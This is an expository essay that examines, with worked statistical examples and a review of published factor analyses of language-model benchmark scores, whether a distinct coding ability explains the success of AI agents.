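# Is programming ability a separate factor behind the success of AI agents?

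## The question and the statistics needed to answer it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and, after further training, can answer questions and carry out instructions. An AI agent is such a model working on a task over many steps. It opens a web page or runs a command, reads the result, and chooses what to do next until it judges the task finished. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Models that score well on programming benchmarks also tend to score well on agent benchmarks.

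In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) concluded from this pattern that programming ability drives agent performance. They found a programming component in the scores of publicly available models and predicted GPT-4's success as an agent from the scores of weaker models. If they are right, more training on code should produce better agents of every kind, including those that sort legal files or book travel. If coding scores and agent scores both merely follow general ability, coding scores would still predict agent success, but no better than any other good test, and there would be no special reason to expect training on code to help an agent with legal files.

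### Agents and the benchmarks that test them

Four benchmarks show the range of what researchers test. HumanEval, the oldest, is a question-and-answer test of programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 164 hand-written Python problems. The model reads a description of a function and writes the function, which must then pass a set of unit tests, small programs that check its output. SWE-bench Verified is closer to a programmer's job. The model receives an existing code base and a report of a problem with it, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. The problems come from open-source Python projects, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that expert engineers reviewed 1,699 of them and kept 500.

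The other two benchmarks include work other than programming. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, such as a browser, a spreadsheet or an image editor. Scripts inspect the computer afterwards to check whether the agent completed the task. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm, with another language model playing the agent's coworkers, and gives agents 175 tasks from engineering, project management, finance, administration and human resources.

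*Agent psychometrics* (2026) defines an agentic benchmark as one in which the model calls tools and explores an environment before submitting a solution, and the grader runs tests or checks the environment's final state. By that definition, HumanEval is a question-and-answer benchmark and the other three are agentic. SWE-bench Verified therefore tests both coding and agentic ability, which makes it hard to use as evidence for a link between the two. If its scores correlate with OSWorld's, the reason may be the programming it involves or the long chain of steps.

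An agentic score also depends on the scaffold, or harness, which is the program that turns a model into an agent by supplying tools, prompts and retries. Xu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks in the simulated firm with the scaffold OpenHands, but 4.0% with another, OWL RolePlay. OWL RolePlay hands web browsing to a helper agent, which often ran out of steps and then, on a second attempt, failed to pick up where it had left off. Published comparisons seldom use the same scaffold for every model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses the benchmark collection of the research group Epoch AI, notes that scores from outside sources generally come from different scaffolds for different models. Some of the difference between two models' scores on an agentic benchmark therefore comes from their scaffolds, and this can obscure a real relation between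 agentic performance and coding skill or create a false one.

### Two worlds with the same correlation

The usual measure of how far two sets of scores go together is the correlation coefficient:

r = covariance of x and y ÷ (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. A rank correlation uses the same calculation on the models' ranks on each benchmark instead of their raw scores. Epoch AI computed rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. Subject matter made surprisingly little difference, since the median was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories.

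Some of this agreement exists because models improve over time. One benchmark in the set covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. The same can happen over a short period when progress is fast. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Those models' scores on any other test would probably correlate with their SWE-Bench Pro scores.

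A high correlation between coding scores and agent scores leaves the main question open even without the effect of time, and a small invented example shows why. Let g stand for a model's general ability and c for a coding ability that is unrelated to g. Put every score on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In world A both abilities matter:

coding test = 0.8g + 0.5c + noise

agent test = 0.8g + 0.4c + noise

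In world B there is no coding ability apart from g, and both tests have the same make-up:

coding test = 0.917g + noise

agent test = 0.917g + noise

The multipliers are called loadings, and they measure how strongly a test depends on each factor. When the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each shared factor. This is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.84 in world A and 0.917 × 0.917 = 0.84 in world B. A plot of coding scores against agent scores would therefore look the same in both worlds, even though c exists only in world A, where a developer could improve agents by working on it alone.

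Worlds A and B differ in whether the better programmers among equally able models are also the better agents. The partial correlation measures this by holding general ability, g, fixed. It subtracts from the raw correlation the part that g accounts for, then divides by the variation that g leaves over. For world A, this gives (0.84 − 0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = 0.20 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.56. For world B, the numerator is zero, so the partial correlation is also zero.

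Nobody can observe g, though, so an analyst has to estimate it from other scores, and the estimate is never perfect. Even if the estimate correlates at 0.9 with the real g, which would be very good, the partial correlation in world B rises from 0 to 0.50. This happens because the estimate misses some of the general ability that the two tests share, and the missed part looks like a coding factor.

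| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation of coding and agent tests | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| With the true g held fixed | 0.56 | 0 |
| With an estimate of g held fixed (correlating at 0.9 with g) | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A leftover correlation between coding and agent scores is therefore weak evidence for a coding factor unless general ability is measured very well. Small samples also make the estimated correlation imprecise. With twenty models, an observed partial correlation of 0.56 is compatible with true values from about 0.14 to 0.81.

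The same difficulty arises with real data. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, took the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tests and removed the part of each score predicted by model size. The average correlation between the tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size is a crude measure of general ability, because models of equal size can be trained very differently. The remaining correlation could therefore come from narrower abilities or from general ability that size doesn't capture.

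### From a table of scores to factors

The standard way to estimate g is to extract it from a large table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis builds new variables out of weighted sums of the old ones. The first component is

z₁ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

where the x's are a model's scores on the p benchmarks and the w's are weights whose squares add up to 1. The method chooses the weights that make z₁ vary as much as possible between models. It then looks for a second weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. On standardised scores the total variance is p, so a component's variance divided by p is its share of the whole. For two tests with a correlation of 0.84 the first component is simply their sum, rescaled, and it captures (1 + 0.84) ÷ 2, or 92%, of the variance.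 That figure is the same in world A and world B. A large first component does not rule out a coding factor, and it is not a pure measure of g either: if half the benchmarks in the table are programming tests, much of what the analyst calls general ability will be programming.

Factor analysis starts from a model of where the scores come from. Charles Spearman developed it, as *Algorithmic jingle jungle* recalls, to explain why people's results on different mental tests all correlate positively, and he attributed this to a single general factor. The equation is

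x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is the list of its factor scores (general ability, perhaps coding ability), L is the table of loadings, and e is the part of each score specific to that benchmark. Principal component analysis amounts to the same equation with e set to zero, as Kearns points out, so it treats every quirk of a benchmark as part of some ability.

This assumption is risky for language model benchmarks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified partly because every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original bug fixes or problem texts from memory. It also audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve reliably, and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. A model's score on this benchmark therefore depends partly on what it saw in training. Factor analysis can put that part into e if other benchmarks do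 not share it.

To see how the method distinguishes the two worlds, suppose we add two tests that involve no programming, say history and law, each with a loading of 0.8 on g and none on c. In world A, the coding and agent tests correlate at 0.84, and every other pair correlates at 0.64. No single factor can produce this pattern. The coding and agent tests would need loadings of about 0.92 to correlate at 0.84, and history and law would then need loadings of about 0.70 to correlate with them at 0.64. But with those loadings, history and law would correlate with each other at only 0.49. In world B, one factor reproduces all six correlations exactly. A second factor therefore shows up when two tests correlate with each other more strongly than their correlations with the other tests would predict.

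The arithmetic does not identify the ability behind the excess. In this example, c could equally well be an ability to see long tasks through, if the coding test also required it. Distinguishing that from programming ability requires short programming tests, like HumanEval, and agentic benchmarks that involve little or no code.

Rotation adds another ambiguity. The loadings of a factor analysis are coordinates, and one can turn the axes without changing how well the model fits. In world A the coding test has loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, the agent test 0.8 and 0.4, and the history test 0.8 and 0. Turning both axes by 32 degrees changes these to 0.94 and 0 for the coding test, 0.89 and −0.08 for the agent test, and 0.68 and −0.42 for the history test, but leaves every correlation the same. An analyst who saw only the second set of numbers might report a broad ability centred on programming, along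 with a smaller dimension on which the history test loads negatively. Common procedures such as varimax pick the rotation in which each test loads highly on one factor and hardly at all on the others. This rotation is easier to interpret, but it fits the data no better than any other. Oblique rotations, unlike varimax, allow the factors to correlate.

The analyst must also decide how many factors to keep, which *Risky Business* calls the most important decision in factor analysis. One method is parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn published in 1965. It extracts components from the real table and from random tables of the same size, then keeps only the real components that are larger than their random counterparts. The result can change with how the data are prepared. On Kearns's 19 tests, parallel analysis suggested five factors for the raw scores and six after the correction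 for model size, with the sixth only just above the random level. Whether a small coding factor appears at all may depend on choices like these.

### Mediation

Ruan and colleagues' claim concerns causes, and a table of loadings does not contain any. The causal version is that general ability makes models better programmers and that better programming makes them better agents. Statisticians call this mediation: one variable affects another by way of a third. In the standard form, which *Methods for Modeling Autocorrelation and Handling Missing Data in Mediation Analysis* sets out, it takes two equations besides the one for the total effect. With general ability as the cause, coding skill as the mediator and agent success as the outcome, and leaving out the constants, they are

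coding skill = a × general ability + error

agent success = c′ × general ability + b × coding skill + error

Path a is the effect of general ability on coding skill. Path b is the effect of coding skill on agent success among models of equal general ability. Path c′ is the direct effect of general ability on agent success, which does not pass through coding skill (the letter is conventional and is unrelated to the coding factor c). The total effect of general ability on agent success is ab + c′.

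If a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c′ = 0.4, a rise of one standard deviation in general ability lifts coding skill by 0.8, which lifts agent success by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The direct path adds another 0.4, so the total effect is 0.8, and coding skill mediates half of it.

Mediation requires both paths. *A cautionary note on the power of the test* describes mediation analysis as a simultaneous test of two theories, one about how the cause changes the mediator and the other about how the mediator changes the outcome. "Coding is a distinct factor" and "coding is a mediator" are therefore different claims. If a coding component is uncorrelated with general ability, path a is zero, and so is the product ab, however large b may be. Such a component can add to the effect of general ability on agent success, but it cannot mediate that effect. This applies to a programming component from a principal component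 analysis, because principal components are uncorrelated by construction. The mediator would have to be coding skill as a whole, including the large part of it that comes from general ability.

Programming could explain agents' success even if factor analysis found no separate coding factor. If general ability completely determined coding skill, there would be no such factor, but the entire effect of general ability on agents' success might still operate through programming. Scores alone couldn't show whether it did, because no two models would have the same general ability but different coding skill. Estimating path b requires models that program better or worse than their general ability would predict, and a distinct coding factor consists of exactly those differences.

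Even if these differences exist, path b is hard to establish, because something else may raise both coding skill and agent success. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* lists the assumptions that mediation analysis needs and states that the assumption of no hidden common cause usually fails, since nobody assigns the mediator at random. With language models, a developer that spends heavily on training with code may also spend heavily on training with long tasks in a browser or a terminal.

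With the three paths above, coding skill and agent success correlate at 0.82. They would also correlate at 0.82 if path b were absent, general ability had a direct effect of 0.8 on each, and the developer's spending created a correlation of 0.5 between the parts of the two that general ability doesn't explain. Every other correlation would be the same too. Extra coding practice makes a better agent only in the first case, but no analysis of these scores can distinguish the two cases. An experiment could do so by improving a model's programming, leaving the rest of its training unchanged, and then measuring its success as an agent.

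### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that general ability drives both coding and agent scores, as in world B. This explanation appears to have strong support, since *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. If it is correct, the link between coding and agent scores should disappear once we control for a good measure of general ability, and knowledge tests should predict agent success about as well as coding tests of the same quality.

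A factor of that size could have more than one cause. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, from a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many abilities separately because customers want them all. Scores rise together in both worlds, but in the contingent one an agent for legal work would improve only if somebody trained it for that work, rather than improving along with everything else.

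A second possibility, World A, is that a separate coding ability causes agent success. If so, short programming tests should predict agent success among models of equal general ability, and training on code alone should produce better agents. If the gains appear only on agentic benchmarks made of software tasks, the finding is close to true by definition, because those tasks already require programming.

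The extra ability may, however, have nothing to do with code. Coding agents and agents that answer customers' complaints equally need to keep to a plan over many steps, notice when something goes wrong and recover from it. Such an agentic factor would raise the scores of both, and short programming tests would do little to help predict those scores. *APTBench* (2025) offers some support. It compared models' scores on single-answer tests, including a coding test, with their scores on agentic benchmarks set in a command-line terminal, a retail shop and an airline. The single-answer tests predicted the agentic results poorly, and a few models did well on every type of agentic benchmark. But *APTBench* also notes that the models' single-answer scores lay close together, while their terminal scores ran from 15 to over 40. A narrow range of scores weakens correlations, so the poor predictions may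 reflect tests that had become too easy.

Finally, code may be the tool that agents act with. In OSWorld, even a mouse click is a line of Python, and Xie and colleagues let agents put clicks and keystrokes inside loops. Xu and colleagues say an agent must be able to write and run programs to do most of the tasks in their simulated firm, and many of those tasks are administrative or financial. Programming ability would then matter whatever the subject of the task, because the agent would use code to do the work. Its importance should depend on the interface, and be smaller when the agent can only choose from a fixed set of actions.

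A tool can be necessary for a task without explaining any of the differences between models. If every model in a comparison writes a correct line of Python for a mouse click, code is necessary for every success in OSWorld but explains none of the gaps in the scores. Models may still differ in how well they write longer programs, which could explain some of the gaps.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. General ability could make a model a better programmer, the interface could let it use that skill to finish tasks, and an agentic factor could determine which of two equally good programmers finishes a forty-step job. How much each one matters may also depend on the kind of work, with programming mattering a lot in a task full of spreadsheets and very little in one that consists of phone calls.

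## Factor analyses of question-and-answer benchmarks

The claim that models differ along a separate programming dimension goes back to Ruan and colleagues, who wanted to predict how abilities grow with scale without the expense of training a series of models for each prediction. They instead gathered the scores of 77 existing base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained by the same recipe in several sizes. The scores came from eight benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande for common sense, TruthfulQA for truthfulness, XWinograd for multilingual ability, GSM8K for mathematics and HumanEval for programming.

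Principal component analysis reduced this table to three numbers per model. The first component, a weighted average of all eight scores, captured nearly 80% of the variance, and Ruan and colleagues call it "general capability". They call the second "reasoning", because it emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third "programming". The three together captured about 97% of the variance, which leaves about 17% for the second and third. Since the method extracts components in order of how much variance they capture, the programming component can account for at most half of this, or about 9%.

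Two signs suggest that this component, though small, is more than random noise. Within most model families, a model's score on it rises linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Using three components also gave better predictions than using more or fewer in most of Ruan and colleagues' experiments, which included forecasts of agents' scores. But a component can be stable and useful for prediction without measuring general programming ability, and there is a specific reason to doubt that this one measures it.

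### A component that rests on one test

HumanEval was the only programming test in the table, so no calculation on the table can show whether its scores depend on a wider coding ability, c. The coding test from world A is 0.8g + 0.5c + noise, where the noise has a variance of 1 − 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.11. A test that doesn't involve c could be 0.8g + 0.6e, where e stands for whatever is peculiar to HumanEval, such as its prompt format or how many of its 164 problems a model saw in training. Both tests correlate at 0.64 with any non-programming test that loads 0.8 on general ability. A second programming test could distinguish them, because it would correlate with HumanEval at 0.89 if both depended on c to the same degree, and at 0.64 if the rest of HumanEval's variance were specific to it.

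If HumanEval is the only programming test in the analysis, the result depends on the statistical method. Factor analysis assigns all the variance that HumanEval does not share with the other tests to the error term, so it finds no coding factor even if one exists. Principal component analysis has no error term, so it will produce a component dominated by HumanEval if that test has more variance of its own than the others do, whether or not a coding factor exists.

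In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied both principal component analysis and factor analysis to the same scores. Several of the principal components depended on a single task, while each factor drew on a group of tasks. They also repeated the factor analysis with each task left out in turn, and the factors rotated by no more than 2.4 degrees. Ruan and colleagues' programming component could not pass that check, because HumanEval is the only programming benchmark in their table.

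Their reasoning component is based on two tests, GSM8K and HumanEval, which are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that require a model to write out an answer rather than choose among options. Answer format can affect factors. For example, in Maimon and colleagues' data, classification tasks clustered on three of the factors and writing tasks on three others.

The choice of models also affects whether a separate coding component appears. Ruan and colleagues deliberately included models trained mainly on code, such as CodeLlama and StarCoder. Suppose 90 general-purpose models have exactly the coding scores that their general ability predicts, and ten models built for code score two standard deviations above their predicted scores. Across all 100 models, the difference between actual and predicted coding scores has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6.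 That is large enough to form its own component, even though the difference is zero for all 90 general-purpose models.

Such a component would describe a real difference, since training on code did make the ten models unusual. But it would not help compare two general-purpose models, which is usually what someone choosing a model for an agent needs to do. Ruan and colleagues report a similar pattern of components among instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so specialised base models may not be the whole explanation. However, that analysis also used HumanEval as its only programming test.

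### Other models and other tests

If a coding factor is a general feature of language models, it should appear in other collections of scores too. Kearns reviews two early analyses of such scores, by Burnell and colleagues (2023) and by Ilić and Gignac (2024), and adds a new one. More recent analyses appear in work by Maimon and colleagues, in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Counting the one by Ruan and colleagues, there are seven analyses, and only theirs has a dimension named after programming.

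| Analysis | Models | Tests | Method | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | General, reasoning, programming |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | Tasks from the HELM collection | Exploratory factor analysis | Comprehension, reasoning, language modelling |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | General, plus reading, writing and domain knowledge as one factor |
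| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Exploratory factor analysis | Five, unnamed |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Exploratory factor analysis | Eight, none for programming |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Exploratory factor analysis | General |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | General |

Ruan and colleagues cite Burnell's result as agreeing with theirs because three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in Burnell's analysis, but the two results agree mostly on the number of factors. Burnell's language modelling factor covers text prediction, the reasoning factor covers mathematics and inductive problems, and the comprehension factor covers a mixture of knowledge, reading and common sense. Kearns lists no programming tests under these factors, so Burnell's analysis was unlikely to find a coding factor.

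The factor model also fitted the data badly. It scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index, a common measure that runs from 0 to 1, while social scientists usually require at least 0.90. Burnell's team attributed the low score to having only 29 language models in the sample.

Ilić and Gignac used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher decides beforehand which tests may load on which factor and then checks whether that structure fits the data. Drawing on a theory of human intelligence, they assigned their tests to fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain knowledge. They did not include a programming factor. The four abilities did not separate: the model that fitted (fit index 0.984) had a general factor behind every test and a single factor that combined reading and writing with domain knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81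 and explained 65.6% of the variance.

Their sample was better than most in that they removed redundant models, keeping 591 of the 3,862 on a public leaderboard. Such leaderboards contain many slightly altered copies of the same model, and a popular family can dominate the correlations if all its copies stay in.

Maimon and colleagues' table is the widest, with 44 tasks, and it produced the most factors. They cover everyday language understanding, fine-grained entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), long documents, truthful instruction-following, specialist knowledge, social judgment, precision, and graduate-level reasoning. No programming test is among the tasks that define these factors. GSM8K loads on both specialist knowledge (0.46) and precision (0.39), whereas in Ruan and colleagues' analysis it belongs to the same reasoning component as HumanEval.

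Eight factors may be too many. Maimon and colleagues kept components with a variance above 1 and aimed to explain 85% of the total variance, and Krakauer mentions the standard objection that the variance cutoff keeps too many factors in small samples. The strongest loading on the social judgment factor is only 0.38. But all eight factors reappeared when the team left out a random 30% of the models, so the structure does not depend on a few models.

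Maimon and colleagues conclude that training on closely matching material mattered more than model size for seven of the eight factors. For example, Falcon-7B-Instruct and the Koala models lead on entailment, which the team attributes to training data with an unusually large share of entailment tasks. If factors arise because developers concentrate on different kinds of material, then a table with several programming tests and some code-trained models would probably yield a coding factor. That factor would reflect what developers chose to train on, as in the "contingent" world that Epoch AI describes.

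### A table with two programming tests

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* is a fairer test because two of its ten benchmarks measure programming directly. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems in a way meant to keep them out of training data, and SciCode consists of coding problems from scientific research. Two other benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench, are agentic. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks in a command-line terminal, and in τ²-bench the model serves a simulated customer. The scores come from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis.

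Parallel analysis supported only one factor. These are the loadings:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading on the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Programming | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 0.861 |
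| Terminal-Bench | Agentic, in a terminal | 0.834 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 0.825 |
| τ²-bench | Agentic, customer service | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 0.768 |

A test's squared loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains. For LiveCodeBench this is 0.926², or 86%, which leaves 14% for everything else, including measurement error. For SciCode, 15% is left. A coding factor separate from this general factor could therefore explain at most about a seventh of the differences between models on either test. This is the tightest limit on a coding factor from any of the seven analyses.

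This result does not rule out a separate coding factor, however, because parallel analysis would have missed a small one. On standardised scores, a factor that explained all the remaining variance in the two programming tests would have a variance of 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29. With ten tests, Horn's original form of parallel analysis sets the threshold for a second component above 1. A small coding factor could reach that threshold only if more programming tests were included.

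The general factor may also include some programming ability. Three of the ten benchmarks involve writing code or commands, and the two programming tests load on the factor more strongly than either test of broad knowledge. A more direct check would compare the observed correlation between LiveCodeBench and SciCode with the one that a single factor predicts, 0.926 × 0.922 = 0.85. A clearly higher correlation would suggest that the two tests share something beyond general ability, but this could just as easily be their method of scoring answers by running them against tests as programming skill.

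A general factor covers only what the benchmarks in the table measure. The same study gave ten models a set of picture puzzles adapted from a human intelligence test, in which the model has to find the rule behind a grid of shapes. Scores on these puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. Ten models is a very small sample, but the result shows how a factor analysis can miss an ability because it included no test of it.

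### School arithmetic with code, science with hard mathematics

Krakauer assembled published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the cells were empty. Only 19 models had scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The first component captured 90% of the variance in these five, with almost equal weights on each. The next captured 7%, with these weights:

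| Benchmark | Weight on the 7% component |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.62 |
| HumanEval | +0.34 |
| MMLU | +0.04 |
| MATH | −0.43 |
| GPQA Diamond | −0.56 |

Counting this as another instance of the programming component would be a mistake, because HumanEval accounts for only 12% of this component's squared weights, against 38% for GSM8K. Krakauer interprets the positive side as procedural execution (step-by-step arithmetic and code) and the negative side as reasoning. Parallel analysis also doesn't support keeping the component. Its variance was 0.35, well below 1.48, the value that components in the shuffled tables exceeded one time in twenty.

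A simpler reading is that the component separates easy tests from hard ones. As ability rises, scores follow an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again near 100%. Suppose three models differ only in ability, with values of −3, 0 and 3 on some scale. With standard logistic curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5, they score 18%, 82% and 99% on an easy test and 1%, 18% and 82% on a hard one. The easy test mainly separates the weakest model from the other two, while the hard test mainly separates the strongest. The two sets of scores correlate at only 0.80, although a single ability produced both. Principal component analysis works with straight lines, so it needs a second component to describe the curve.

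GSM8K and HumanEval were the easier tests for the models in Krakauer's sample, and GPQA Diamond and MATH were the harder ones, so a curve of this kind would set the first pair against the second, as observed. The same effect could have contributed to Ruan and colleagues' reasoning component, since GSM8K and HumanEval were the hard tests for the small base models in that sample and were again grouped together.

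Kearns's factor analysis of the unconverted scores on the 19 reasoning tests gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, and the next largest had 16%. Kearns then converted the scores to a scale that straightens the S-curve and added model size as a cause of the factors. This analysis gave two factors of similar size, with 41% and 36%. Kearns credits the change to the inclusion of model size, on the view that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for it. But a version with the straightened scores and no model size produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the straightening seems to account for most of the change. An apparently overwhelming general factor can therefore depend on the scale used to record the scores.

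### Why a component cannot fail

Kearns objects more broadly that principal components are not testable as a map of abilities. A factor model with a few factors predicts every correlation in the table, and it can fail to match the real ones, as did the model of four human abilities that Ilić and Gignac tried first. Principal component analysis makes no such prediction. It reproduces any table exactly if there are as many components as tests, and approximates it as closely as possible if there are fewer. Because there will always be a third component, and some test will always weigh most in it, HumanEval's prominence there only describes Ruan and colleagues' table, and no result could have refuted it.

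Components might still be useful for predicting scores on new tests, which was Ruan and colleagues' main purpose. Kearns checked this by holding out each of the 19 tests in turn and estimating abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between those abilities and the held-out test on the lowest 80% of scores and used it to predict the highest 20%. The abilities from the factor model gave smaller errors than principal components on 12 of the 19 tests, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. A difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.64), so components did about as well in practice.

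When Kearns examines the components individually, though, the smaller ones contribute little. Only the first of five principal components was visibly related to held-out scores on a test in which models identify the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. This is only one test, and it requires reading code rather than writing it, but the result suggests a useful standard for a programming component: it should predict scores on programming tests that were not used to construct it, beyond what general ability predicts. Ruan and colleagues' table had no second programming test on which to check this.

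### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell, as developers moved from making similar models larger to building ones that specialise in long reasoning or tool use. If so, older analyses that found one dominant factor would be a poor guide to current models, and a coding factor might be emerging now. The evidence is a comparison of four periods on four benchmarks.

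| Period | Models | Variance captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

These samples are far too small to establish a trend. Four models can differ from their average in at most three independent directions, so even random scores on four unrelated benchmarks would, on average, give the first component at least half the variance. The drop to 64% therefore provides little information, and Krakauer concedes that four models cannot confirm a second factor. The comparison between the two middle periods is better supported, with five benchmarks and seven models in each period. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, which Krakauer regards as real divergence between models. But with only seven models, one or two unusual ones could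 produce that fall. It could also occur if the models became more similar in general ability, because errors and quirks would then make up a larger share of the remaining variation.

Krakauer's correction for time is more convincing, and it shows that steady progress accounts for only part of the general factor. Release date alone explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in each benchmark's scores. After Krakauer subtracted this trend from the scores of all 19 models, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively.

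Another argument for hidden specialisation rests on a negative average correlation that removing the first component would produce anyway. After its removal, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative and the mean of all ten was −0.24, from which Krakauer concludes that models trade knowledge against code. When the first component weights five tests almost equally, removing it makes each model's five leftover scores add up to nearly zero, so a model that is above expectation on some tests must be below it on others. Five leftovers of equal variance that sum to zero correlate at −1/4 on average, whatever the models are like. The mean of −0.24 is therefore no evidence of a trade-off, although the differences between pairs may still carry some information. GSM8K and HumanEval, for instance, had a leftover correlation of +0.53.

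Among the 156 models of the neuropsychological study, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and both programming tests load above 0.8 on the same factor, which implies correlations of about 0.76. In Krakauer's data, HumanEval correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, and Krakauer suggests that writing code and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. But only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks in that comparison, so the result is compatible with true correlations from about −0.64 to 0.69. The neuropsychological study is better evidence of how programming and knowledge are related in recent models, because its sample is much larger and its programming tests are newer.

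## Factor analyses that include agentic benchmarks

Most factor analyses of language models include no agentic benchmarks, so they cannot show whether agent success depends on a separate coding ability. Adding agentic benchmarks only partly solves this problem, because most of them consist largely of programming.

### The programming in agentic benchmarks

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the work Americans do for a living. A language model matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to the job families and activities in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. On a sample of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

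The tasks came overwhelmingly from computing and mathematics, and most of those were programming tasks, although this job family accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Other kinds of office work hardly appeared, even where people do most of it on a computer:

| Job family | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
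| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, since software tasks are easy to describe in words and easy to check automatically.

Their count classifies tasks by subject rather than by what the agent has to do, so it probably understates the role of programming. They do not class GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, as software engineering. But *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) points out that GAIA's coding tasks generally require the agent to write a program from scratch and run it. They count TheAgentCompany as general digital work, though most of its tasks also require the agent to write programs.

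Benchmark labels vary between sources. Wang and colleagues class both Terminal-Bench and the original SWE-bench as software engineering, while the *benchpress score matrix*, a public catalogue of benchmarks and scores, lists Terminal-Bench as agentic and SWE-bench Verified as coding. A factor that raised scores on both Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench could therefore be called either agentic or coding.

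This overlap limits what factor analysis can find. Let a be an agentic ability unrelated to general ability, g, and to coding ability, c. If every agentic benchmark score in a table includes 0.3c + 0.3a, factor analysis can recover only the sum c + a from those benchmarks. Separating the two requires short programming tests or long tasks without code.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzes ten benchmarks, including two programming tests, LiveCodeBench and SciCode, and two agentic tests, Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench, the second of which covers customer service. A single factor explained about 85% of the variance in each programming test, but only 70% in Terminal-Bench and 67% in τ²-bench. About twice as much variance is therefore left unexplained in the agentic tests, so a separate agentic factor could explain more than a separate coding factor could.

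Some of that unexplained variance is noise, though probably not most of it. The telecom part of τ²-bench has 114 tasks, so the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% would have a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. If models' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, this error would account for less than 6% of the variance. Scaffolds and the simulated customer's behaviour could add more noise.

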